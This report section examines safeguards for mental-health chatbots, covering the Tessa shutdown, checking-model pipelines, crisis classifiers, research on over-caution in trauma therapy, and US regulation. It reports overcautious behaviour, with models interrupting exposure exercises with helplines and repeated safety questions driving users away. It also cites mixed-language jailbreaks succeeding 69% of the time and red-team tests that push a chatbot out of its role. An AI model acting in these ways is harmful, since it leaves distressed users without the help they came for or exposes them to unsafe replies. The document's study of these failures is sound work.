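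## Which safeguards reduce harmful replies, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to prevent harmful replies by changing how they train the model, limiting what it draws on, or checking what it writes. These safeguards block different routes to harm. Developers can also filter the pretraining text, which seems to do little about harmful attitudes, or add operator instructions, such as the teen-aware ones that reduced failures in SAFE-Teen.

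| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | Replace generated replies | Repeated harmful text, hallucination | Replies that don't fit the message |
| Vetted material | Enters the model's input before it answers | Repeated harmful text, hallucination | Few answers outside the material |
| Checking model | Between the draft reply and the user | Any fault it has instructions to look for | Delay, computing costs, false alarms |
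| Training on clinical examples | Changes the model's weights | Sycophancy, omissions, poor crisis replies | Experts' time, possible side effects |
| Crisis classifier | Reads the conversation for signs of danger | Missed danger | Needless interruptions |
| Human review | Before or after a reply or an alert | Mistakes that software misses | Staff time, delay, loss of privacy |

### Tessa and the limits of fixed scripts

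The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) shut down the chatbot Tessa in 2023. Tessa began as a largely scripted system, which should have prevented it from hallucinating or repeating harmful text from the web.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022) describes how Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues built Tessa, a chatbot for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa led them through eight conversations on subjects such as body image and critical comments. The team wrote the replies in advance, and a small AI component helped select the next one by classifying the user's answer as positive, negative or unclear.

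Many of Tessa's replies were still inappropriate. When Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, one wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user, asked for a healthy eating goal, proposed not eating, and Tessa praised their hard work. Neither reply is harmful in itself, but Tessa's writers had expected users to answer differently. They later replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The new reply to the second user thanked them for thinking about the question. It no longer praised the plan, but it didn't challenge it.

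After these repairs, the team read another 26,305 user comments and found only minor errors. The programme also reduced concerns about weight and shape among women at risk, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, a paper about a later chatbot.

In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that used a generative model to answer questions. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's founder considered this part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have agreed. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa offered tips on healthy eating and then on losing weight. NEDA took Tessa offline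 within a day of receiving her screenshots. According to Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, this was less than a week after the charity announced that Tessa would replace its human helpline staff.

Maxwell said the advice sounded like what a commercial weight-loss programme had told her as a child, so it may well have come from ordinary diet advice on the web. About 2,500 people had used Tessa. According to Gizmodo, Maxwell pointed out in a later post that outsiders can't tell how many of them received similar replies.

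The script may have been at fault too. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity had complained that Tessa urged users to swap "unhealthy" snacks for "healthy" ones, which can reinforce rigid rules about food. Cass's founder said this wording was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. One of Tessa's designers denied that her team had written it. The safety of a script therefore depends on controlling who can edit it.

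Sharp, Torous and West (2023) warn in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that results for a scripted chatbot may not apply to one that generates text, and that results for a generative chatbot may no longer hold after a software upgrade. The trial of Tessa tested a version without the new feature, so it provided no evidence about the version Maxwell used.

Scripts can still work for narrow tasks. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high user satisfaction with JEM, a scripted chatbot for body image and eating disorders, although a satisfaction survey is weak evidence of safety. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes a chatbot that responds to danger by giving crisis contacts or ending the session, but can't alert anyone itself.

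### Vetted answers and models that check them

A language model can rephrase an explanation or answer a follow-up question, which a script usually can't. Developers can keep some of that flexibility by having the model answer from expert-approved material. Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, combined approved material with several models that check each reply.

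One chatbot teaches people about schizophrenia from a manual of about 12,000 words, which a patient advocacy organisation wrote in consultation with patients, carers and professionals. Its developers divided the manual into 28 sections. GPT-4 starts with only a short description of each section. When a user asks a question, the model requests the sections it needs, usually one or two, and the software adds their text to the conversation. The model then writes an answer and cites its source.

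A model can ignore the text it has been given, especially in a long conversation, so three copies of the cheaper GPT-3.5 check the chatbot's draft reply. One compares it with the cited section, one looks for claims without a source, and one checks the tone and whether the chatbot has slipped into another role, such as therapist. The researchers gave each copy a single job because a narrower task made its judgments closer to people's. If any of the three finds a problem, GPT-4 judges review the draft and either accept it, attach a warning, or reject it. Another copy of GPT-4 rewrites rejected drafts. The chatbot also receives the criticism, to make it less likely to repeat the mistake.

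If a user asks, "Should I quit my medication?", the manual's advice on medication goes into the model's input, and a draft that adds the model's own opinion should fail the first or second check. Waaler and colleagues initially wanted to forbid every statement without a source, but that made the chatbot too rigid. They then allowed unsourced statements that were uncontroversial and relevant, as long as the chatbot admitted that it had no source and told the user to check with someone qualified.

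To test the checks, the researchers talked to the chatbot until it began to drift towards acting as an expert on diet, social skills or activism. GPT-4 then took over as the user and asked four more questions to push it further. They repeated this three times for each role, with and without the checks, and three people scored the replies from 0 to 4 for keeping to the rules. With the checks on, 29 of 36 replies scored at least 3, compared with 3 of 36 without them. (The paper's abstract gives the pass mark as 2, but these counts match a pass mark of 3. At 2, the figures are 30 and 8.)

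That is a large effect, but it measures how well replies followed the rules, not how much harm they did. A reply without a source could earn full marks if it admitted having none and recommended verification. The three raters came from a computer science department, and no patients took part. Even with the checks on, five of the nine conversations contained a reply that scored 0, and two of those five ended with one. The part of the system meant to direct people in crisis to emergency contacts was still at an early stage.

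The researchers also tested for false alarms by asking ten ordinary questions about schizophrenia. The checks flagged two answers, and most of the raters agreed with the criticism both times. Ten questions are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the 95% upper bound on their rate is 26%. Adding checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If three judges each wrongly object to 5% of good replies, and their errors are independent, about 14% of good replies will meet at least one objection ($1 - 0.95^3$). The second round of judges can correct some of these errors, but a rejected reply then takes about eight model calls instead of one.

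Combining checks may also catch fewer harmful replies than it appears to. Two judges that each miss 20% of harmful replies would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were independent. But judges built on similar models tend to miss the same things, such as indirect signs of suicide risk, and if they made exactly the same mistakes, they would still miss 20% together. Waaler and colleagues point out a similar weakness in their rule for uncontroversial statements. A common misconception can pass as a basic fact because so many people repeat it.

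A checking model can also look for harm to the user instead of missing sources. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which simulated users' mental health got worse in 34.4% of interactions with popular character-based chatbots. Adding a checking system called EmoGuard significantly reduced that rate. The simulated users were language models filling in symptom questionnaires, so the result is a reason to test such a system with people but doesn't show that it protects them.

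### Training on clinical examples

Vetted material does little to stop a chatbot from agreeing with a user who feels hopeless, because agreeing requires no facts. To change this behavior, developers usually post-train the model on examples of good replies.

Nazar, Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, explain the method for health care in general. Each example contains an instruction, an input such as a patient's question, and the reply an expert would want. Training usually needs at least a few thousand examples, and often tens of thousands. Clinicians can write them all, which is slow, or a model can write them, which requires careful checking. In a mixed approach, experts wrote 167 examples and GPT-4 expanded them to more than 52,000. AlpaCare, the model trained on this set, beat earlier medical models by up to 38.1% on medical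 instructions. But any gap in the original 167 could recur throughout the larger set.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the GPT-5 update of October 2025. By OpenAI's own measure, the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards.

Specialised training can also backfire. Suhas and colleagues cite a Japanese medical safety test of 27 models in which models with extra medical training were easier to talk into unsafe answers. Maini and colleagues found that training on school mathematics weakened a model's refusals. In another study that Suhas and colleagues cite, general-purpose models did better than therapy chatbots on 67% of measures of how well they corrected biased thinking. A company that trains a model on therapy conversations therefore needs to repeat its safety tests afterwards, including those the original model passed.

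### Detecting a crisis and bringing in people

A crisis classifier is a separate program that reads the conversation and estimates how likely the user is to be in danger. When the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the software acts, for instance by showing a helpline banner, sending a fixed reply or alerting a person. Chung, Dyer and Brocki (2023), in *Challenges of Large Language Models for Mental Health Counseling*, proposed an early version, in which a fixed decision tree would take over from the model whenever a message suggested the user was suicidal.

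The right threshold depends on what happens next. If $p$ is the chance that the user is in danger, $B$ is the benefit of stepping in when they are, and $C$ is the harm of stepping in when they are not, then stepping in does more good than harm on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

A banner that the user can ignore does little harm. If $B$ is 99 times $C$, the banner should appear whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Telling a relative or ending the conversation can do much more harm if the alarm is false, and if $B$ is only three times $C$, the threshold rises to 25%.

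Simple crisis detectors can raise false alarms that drive users away. Tessa's crisis module reacted to key words. One user wrote that she would move on from negative talk about her body because she was only "hurting myself with these conversations". Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life, then kept repeating safety questions. She left and did not return. The module went off nine times during the study, and the team kept it on in case one of the alarms was real.

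More advanced safeguards can fail when people write in ways the developers did not plan for. Suhas and colleagues cite a study in which attempts to get past chatbots' safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English but 69% when the messages mixed languages. Many bilingual people mix languages when they are upset, but the study tested deliberate attacks, not ordinary requests for help.

People can catch some of what software misses, but reading takes time. Tessa's seven reviewers needed up to 60 hours to read more than 150,000 messages, or about 2,500 an hour. At that speed, a service with ten million messages a day would need 500 full-time readers. Large companies therefore use software to select the few conversations that a person sees. Smaller services can instead have a model suggest replies to a therapist, who decides what to send. Chung and colleagues describe such "co-pilot" tools, which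 prevent more harm but lose much of the speed and low cost that attract people to chatbots.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system that combines a classifier with human review. An adult user can name a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If the classifier detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no details of the chat. An hour could be too long for someone in immediate danger, so ChatGPT also continues to recommend helplines and emergency services.

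NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) checked how easily people could find the feature. ChatGPT had not mentioned it to the reporter, her editor or several other users, and it did not come up when a colleague opened a new account. When the reporter asked about it, ChatGPT's voice version at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature wasn't yet available by voice and that adoption was good, but gave no numbers.

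In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people with experience of suicidal thoughts asked for a similar feature because they could set it up while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which may stop them from naming anyone. The feature is therefore likely to miss many of the most isolated users.

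OpenAI has also tried to make ChatGPT notice danger that builds up over time. ChatGPT now writes safety summaries that carry signs of risk from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about when to create these summaries and how long to use them. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT for Context-Aware Safety in Sensitive Talks* reports a 39% improvement on self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, by OpenAI's own measure. The summaries reduce users' privacy because the company has to keep a record of when they seemed at risk.

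Anthropic uses a classifier that shows helplines when a conversation with Claude suggests suicide or self-harm. The company also offers a safety plan and a worldwide directory of services, and describes separate work to reduce sycophancy. According to its published protocol, staff assess reports from other users and third parties about users at risk, and Claude "is not a substitute for professional mental health care".

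Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Claude is meant for adults. It found that Claude offered crisis help when testers signalled self-harm and maintained this response when they pushed back or changed the subject. It still advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health support, because Claude could not reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. The safeguards worked best on open signs of crisis, which are also what classifiers detect most easily.

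### When caution does harm

Suhas and colleagues argue that habits that make a chatbot safer in ordinary conversation can disrupt therapy. Their main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. With a therapist's support, the patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and tolerates the distress, to learn that it is bearable. If the therapist keeps interrupting with breathing exercises or assurances of safety, the patient can keep avoiding the memory, which the treatment is meant to stop.

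The researchers took 250 moments from artificial therapy conversations and had four models reply as the therapist. Three other models judged whether each reply acknowledged the patient's distress, suited the therapy, and followed its protocol. All four models had nearly perfect average scores for acknowledging distress, from 0.91 to 1, but they scored much lower for suitability when the material was severe.

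| Model | Suitability, routine moments (12) | Suitability, near crisis (175) | Suitability, imminent risk (6) | Following the protocol, imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The most common fault was bringing the patient back to the present in the middle of the memory. In 274 flagged cases, the models added mentions of helplines or emergency services to a controlled exercise. In 49 cases, Gemini responded as if the remembered emergency were happening now. For example, its reply to a patient who recalled being held hostage included advice to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

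The figures for imminent risk are uncertain because they rest on only six cases, and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet 4.6 on those cases, 0.72 and 0.33. GPT-5.4 chose the cases in this group, and one of them is the hostage memory, so "imminent risk" may partly mean upsetting content rather than present danger. The 175 cases near crisis are better evidence, and they show a smaller drop. No clinician checked the scores, and the judges barely agreed on suitability (0.27 after correcting for chance), mostly because Claude Opus 4.6 was far stricter than GPT-5.4.

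A second test used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers added thoughts of self-harm to 29 harmless exercises. GPT-OSS-20B completed 92% of the original exercises but 71% of the altered ones. Sonnet 4.6 nearly always finished the exercise, but the share of its replies flagged for adding a question or comment about safety rose from 0.7% to 31%. Qwen and Gemini responded much as they had before.

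The results from Suhas and colleagues don't support their view that the same failure occurs in both therapies. Qwen and Gemini did badly in the first test but were the steadiest in the second, while Sonnet 4.6 went from best to second worst. The researchers also didn't compare models with and without safety training, so they can't show that this training caused the faults. GPT-OSS-20B's unfinished replies could just be due to the limits of a small model.

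The second test also penalises behaviour that other tests require. When a client mentions thoughts of self-harm, VERA-MH gives its worst rating to a chatbot that never finds out whether the client is safe. By that standard, Sonnet 4.6's safety questions were right and the uninterrupted exercises from Qwen and Gemini were dangerous. A therapist can resolve this conflict because they know the client, have already assessed the risk and can see how the client is coping. A chatbot usually can't, because it has only the text.

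Most people who describe a trauma to ChatGPT are not in exposure therapy, and a helpline number may be useful to them. The study matters more for purpose-built tools that claim to deliver a particular treatment, and for patients who use a general-purpose chatbot between sessions. Someone whose therapist has asked them to sit with their anxiety may instead ask ChatGPT for reassurance, and a kind, cautious reply would help them avoid the exercise.

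Caution can also drive people away, as it did with the user caught in Tessa's safety questions. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 250 therapy replies, 20 were empty or nearly empty, and 16 of those were to patients near crisis. Someone who has just described an assault for the first time could easily take such a reply as a judgement on what they wrote. These failures are avoidable, though, as Sonnet 4.6 accounted for only two of the 274 cases in which models inserted crisis services into the trauma exercises.

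## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Safeguards lower the rate of harmful replies but don't bring it to zero, so someone has to decide what rate is low enough. *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Wright, 2025) cites a survey of people who had used language models for psychological support. Of these people, 63.4% said their mental health had improved and 9.0% had encountered harmful replies. Whether 9.0% is too high depends on how bad those replies were, how much the other replies helped, and what these people would have done without a chatbot.

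### Comparing a chatbot with the alternative

Suppose that a good conversation does a person an amount of good $b$, a harmful one does an amount of damage $h$, and whatever the person would have done instead is worth $v$. A chatbot that goes wrong in a share $r$ of conversations beats the alternative on average if

$$(1-r)\,b - r\,h > v \quad\Rightarrow\quad r < \frac{b-v}{b+h}$$

The table assumes that one harmful conversation does as much damage as 99 good ones do good.

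| What the person would otherwise do | Assumed value of the alternative | Highest acceptable rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1% |
| Search the web | Half a good chatbot conversation | 0.5% |
| Call a helpline | Nine tenths of one | 0.1% |
| See a therapist | Two | None |

These values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how much the acceptable risk depends on what help the chatbot replaces. A chatbot that goes wrong in 0.5% of conversations would be good enough for someone with no other help, but that rate would be five times too high for someone who would otherwise call a helpline. Someone who gave up a therapist to use a chatbot would be worse off even if it never went wrong.

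Averages also don't show who benefits and who is harmed. If a chatbot slightly cheers up a thousand people with ordinary worries but strengthens one man's delusions until he needs hospital treatment, the benefits may outweigh the harm overall, but he receives none of them. A single risk limit for all users would allow this, so a fair standard needs separate limits for the groups most at risk.

### Precaution and access

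The precautionary argument is that developers should have to show that a chatbot is safe before people in distress use it, as drug companies must for a new medicine. Ohu, Burrell and Jones (2025), in *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives*, argue that language models should support therapists rather than replace them, and that companies have released therapy apps faster than anyone has tested or regulated them. They are most concerned about adolescents and cite a study in which therapy and companion chatbots endorsed harmful suggestions in nearly a third of vignettes about teenagers in crisis.

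That figure comes from deliberately difficult cases, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The argument about severity is stronger. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) points out that precautions should reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a reply that contributes to a death can justify strict rules even if such replies are rare. It also notes that a few bad cases can make many people distrust mental health care, and that trust is slow to return.

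Supporters of wider access reply that delay also does harm. In *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*, a discussion paper for the British charity Centre for Mental Health, Gilbert reports that one in five adults in England has a common mental health condition and that only about half of people with such conditions receive treatment, mostly medication. Garcia and colleagues report that parts of the rural United States have more than 30,000 people for each psychiatrist. According to Ohu and colleagues, parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia can have more than 500,000 people for each mental health professional.

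These shortages show that people need more care, but not that chatbots provide it. Better evidence comes from a 2026 trial by Kuta and colleagues, described by Gilbert, that compared a purpose-built tool, ChatGPT and a control group. Symptoms of depression fell significantly more in both chatbot groups than in the control group, although many people using the purpose-built tool dropped out. The trial supports the access argument for general-purpose chatbots, which most earlier trials did not test. However, average symptoms can improve even if a few people are seriously harmed.

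### What users would do without a chatbot

The access argument is strongest for people who would otherwise get no support, but it isn't clear how many users that describes. In Mind's survey, people who had used a chatbot instead of formal support were more likely to say they preferred AI than to say they couldn't access formal support. Some of those who preferred AI might never have gone to a therapist anyway, so they may have lost nothing by using a chatbot, but others may have put off treatment that would have worked better.

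Therapists are the most demanding comparison. They did better than all the older models in Moore and colleagues' small test, and they can also notice over several weeks that a patient is getting worse, which the test didn't measure.

Many people use both a chatbot and a therapist. Gilbert, who has had serious mental health problems, asked ChatGPT about withdrawal symptoms while he was reducing a medicine, and found its answers useful. Over the next few weeks he turned to it more and more for reassurance. It then encouraged his theory that eye movements caused his anxiety, a theory his doctors and therapists had never taken seriously. When he showed the conversation to his therapist, the therapist told him to stop. Gilbert later went back to using ChatGPT, more cautiously. ChatGPT had filled a gap in his care but had also reinforced a preoccupation, and his therapist could recognize when it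 was doing harm. Someone without a therapist would need the help more, but would also be less protected from the harm.

For factual questions, the fairest comparison for a chatbot is usually a web search. A search can also lead to false or dangerous pages, but it shows where each answer comes from. A chatbot can correct a misunderstanding or ask a follow-up question, which a web page can't. To compare the two directly, researchers could have people with the same worry use one or the other, then ask clinicians to judge what each person believed afterwards.

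In a crisis, a helpline is a better choice than a chatbot because it offers a trained person, provided that someone answers. *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan, 2024) includes a case in which a user says that nobody is picking up. People can also use both, so a comparison between chatbots and helplines can easily miss the good a chatbot does by persuading a reluctant user to call, and the harm it does by keeping a user talking who would otherwise have called.

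A general-purpose chatbot serves all of these people with the same model and often can't tell which of them it is talking to. Any single limit will therefore be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

### Limiting what the chatbot does

Another way to control risk is to limit the tasks a model performs. Grabb and colleagues divide mental health care into triage (deciding who is most urgent), diagnosis, treatment, monitoring and documentation. An AI system with low autonomy might only write up appointments, and a person would approve most of its actions. A system with high autonomy might do all five tasks with little human approval.

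Grabb and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic with a long waiting list of people with symptoms of depression. An AI system sorts them by severity and manages the mildest cases itself, including medication for some, while people with moderate or severe depression also see a clinician. Grabb and colleagues offer the example so that people can debate a specific arrangement before it exists, but they don't endorse it.

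Grabb and colleagues propose five default behaviours, in rough order of priority: prevent harm to the user, prevent harm to others, avoid sycophancy, respect the user's right to make decisions about their own health, and encourage the user to flourish. These can conflict. A clinic worried about lawsuits may want the system never to discuss suicide, while a patient may need to talk about it. If the system detects immediate danger, it could keep talking, message a relative or call an ambulance, and each option takes more control away from the patient than the one before. Grabb and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether patients, clinics or developers should settle such conflicts.

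To find out whether models were ready for mental health support, researchers tested ten general-purpose models in March 2024 and four models with extra medical or mental health training in August. Psychiatrists helped write 16 cases covering suicide and self-harm, depression, psychosis, mania and thoughts of killing someone. Each case was either one message or three fixed messages. The researchers ran each case five times per model, and at least two psychiatrists labelled every conversation safe, borderline or unsafe.

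Claude 3 Opus did best, with 12 cases rated safe, four borderline and none unsafe. Mistral 7B did worst, with 12 unsafe. Every general-purpose model except Claude 3 Opus struggled with mania, for instance when a user who had not slept for two days wanted help planning a risky trip. Extra medical training did not consistently help, and two of the specialised models did so badly that the researchers left them out of the comparison.

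Grabb and colleagues rightly say that five safe runs don't show that a model is safe. With no failures in five runs, the failure rate for that case could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper bound). The psychiatrists also found that many of the "safe" replies were too guarded to be much use.

The researchers then asked several models whether the users in some of the unsafe conversations were in an emergency and whether the replies were safe. The smallest Llama 2 model identified the emergency every time, but it also labelled 90% of the unsafe replies as safe. It may simply have tended to answer yes, and the test included no ordinary conversations to check this.

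All of these models are now obsolete, so their scores are of historical interest, but the newer chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested also did worst with psychosis and mania.

### Moving from assistant to therapist in stages

Stade and colleagues propose introducing language models into therapy in stages, which they compare to the stages of developing self-driving cars. Emergency braking assists a driver, adaptive cruise control does part of the driving while the driver watches, and a fully autonomous car needs no driver. Their clinical example is cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia.

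| Stage | What the model does | What the therapist does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Collects the patient's sleep diary | Provides the treatment | Supervising the model adds work |
| Collaborative | Summarises the diary and drafts a sleep schedule | Checks and adapts the draft | Busy therapists stop checking |
| Fully autonomous | Delivers the whole course of treatment | Doesn't review it beforehand | The model misses a suicide risk or gives harmful care |

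Stade and colleagues expect structured treatments, such as this one or exposure therapy for a specific phobia, to reach the later stages before treatments that depend on open-ended questioning. They leave open whether full autonomy should ever be the goal, partly because it isn't clear who would be responsible for malpractice.

The first two stages fit the precautionary argument well, but they require a therapist. They help people without one only if they save therapists enough time to see more patients, but therapists with larger caseloads have less time to check drafts. General-purpose chatbots have skipped the first two stages. A person who asks ChatGPT to treat their insomnia gets something close to the third stage, and no therapist has tested or approved it.

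### Certifying one use at a time

Garcia and colleagues argue that no test before release can cover every patient, because people with a mental illness may understand ordinary words in unusual ways. For example, advice to hide and call the police would suit most people who write that a drug cartel is after them, but it may strengthen the delusion of someone with paranoid schizophrenia.

Garcia and colleagues expect that training a model on conversations with people who have schizophrenia would help it respond to common patterns. But patients with the same diagnosis vary. They cite an estimate that major depression can appear in up to 227 combinations of symptoms, and patients' circumstances differ too. In their example, a woman becomes paranoid when her routine breaks down. Snow closes the only shop nearby just as she fears running out of medication, and her partner, who usually calms her,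 is stuck at work. A chatbot could sensibly suggest calling her partner, but the suggestion would remind her how alone she is.

They therefore propose certifying a chatbot for a particular use with a particular group of patients, in four phases:

1. Clinicians closely supervise a small trial with low-risk patients, such as people with mild depression, and look for the point at which the chatbot starts to fail.
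2. The trial expands to similar groups, such as people who have both depression and anxiety. A good result with mild anxiety would not justify use with psychosis.
3. The chatbot becomes more widely available, but only for the uses and groups already tested, and with records that allow investigators to reconstruct failures.
4. Monitoring continues. A major update or a new group of users requires a new assessment, and regulators can withdraw approval if they find harm.

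This phased approach fits the evidence better than a single pass mark, because a chatbot's failure rate varies widely with the user's condition and can change after an update. But someone must still decide what result is good enough to move to the next phase, and the proposal gives no threshold. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't explain how to repair a model after a failure.

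Human therapists can't anticipate every patient either, so the argument from unusual patients is weaker than it may seem. But therapists have the advantage of seeing the patient's face and often knowing their history. Garcia and colleagues concede that the woman in the snowstorm couldn't have seen a therapist that day, so a limited chatbot might still have been better than nothing. The most practical difficulty is that certification works only if someone can keep uncertified chatbots away from patients, and hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT.

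### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Whether a chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. If a company claims its chatbot can diagnose, treat or cure depression, it must show the FDA that the chatbot is safe and effective before selling it. If the company instead says the same chatbot helps people relax and reflect on their day, it can usually sell the chatbot as a wellness product without that evidence.

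Wright, of the American Psychological Association, spoke to the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025, when it met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The committee advises the FDA but doesn't make rules. Wright knew of no AI chatbot that the FDA had cleared to treat a mental disorder, but expected some soon. General-purpose chatbots and companion apps fall outside the FDA's rules because their makers don't present them as treatments, even though many people use them for support. The association wants regulators to consider how people use a product as well as what its maker intends.

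That change would close a large gap, but it would be hard to decide which products to cover. People also use search engines, novels and video games to cope with depression, and few would want the FDA to approve those. A narrower rule could apply once a company knows that many users rely on its product in a crisis, as OpenAI's own estimates show for ChatGPT.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. Gilbert notes that general-purpose chatbots may therefore fall outside medical regulation in Britain too, and that the health service can't see most of this use. NHS England can advise people not to use them as therapists, but it doesn't control whether they do.

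Current rules give companies a reason to avoid medical claims. A company that tests its chatbot in trials and wants to call it a treatment faces much more scrutiny than one that promises only companionship. In Liao and colleagues' test, the companion apps were among the most harmful products.

### What US states require

*State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide from the maker of a wellbeing app, reports that no federal statute covers AI therapy. It describes six states' laws on AI therapy or mental health chatbots, which fill part of the gap. In 2026, legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 bills on chatbots, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

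| State | Status | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | In force since May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type |
| Nevada | In force since July 2025 | AI may not claim to be a therapist or doctor, and companies may not offer AI programmed specifically to provide mental health care |
| Illinois | In force since August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it |
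| Rhode Island | In force since June 2026 | Nearly the same as Illinois |
| Tennessee | In force since July 2026 | Companies may not advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Vermont | Passed in June 2026 | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it |

Maximum fines range from $2,500 per violation in Utah to $15,000 in Nevada. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) gives a slightly different list in November. It adds Colorado and Maine and leaves out Utah, which regulates such chatbots but allows them. It counts Tennessee as having a ban, although the state's law restricts only how companies describe their products.

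California's bill SB 903 would have stopped companies from offering or advertising therapy by a companion chatbot and limited licensed professionals to using AI for administrative and supporting tasks, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. Senator Padilla's office, which promoted the bill, argued that AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". The Senate passed it by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

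Even if the bill had become law, its effect would have depended largely on how companies described their products. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill defined psychotherapy as services to diagnose or treat a disorder, and excluded peer support. A company could have tried to avoid the ban by calling its chatbot a supportive peer. Bans on chatbot therapy also probably do little about ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as a therapist. They could make some people less safe if a company stops offering a purpose-built tool with clinical safeguards in a state and users switch to a general-purpose chatbot without those safeguards.

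A second group of laws applies to companion chatbots whether or not anyone calls them therapy. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states, including New York and California. They require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, and to have a protocol for referring people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The protocol requirement addresses a serious failure, since the companion apps in Liao and colleagues' test rarely referred anyone to crisis help. But a protocol that responds only when someone mentions suicide would miss less direct warning signs, such as a girl writing that she has been giving away her favourite things.

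The newest laws concern children. California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to undergo independent child safety audits and lets families sue if a violation harms a child (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In October, New York's governor signed a law that bars chatbot features that encourage self-harm or present the chatbot as human when the user is a minor. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

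As these sources describe them, the state laws regulate who may offer therapy, what companies may claim and what they must do in a crisis, but don't set a maximum rate of harmful replies. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot therefore still decides what rate is low enough to release a new model, and the courts may later decide whether that rate was low enough. Independent audits could at least let outsiders see the rate the developer accepted, if the law required companies to publish it.
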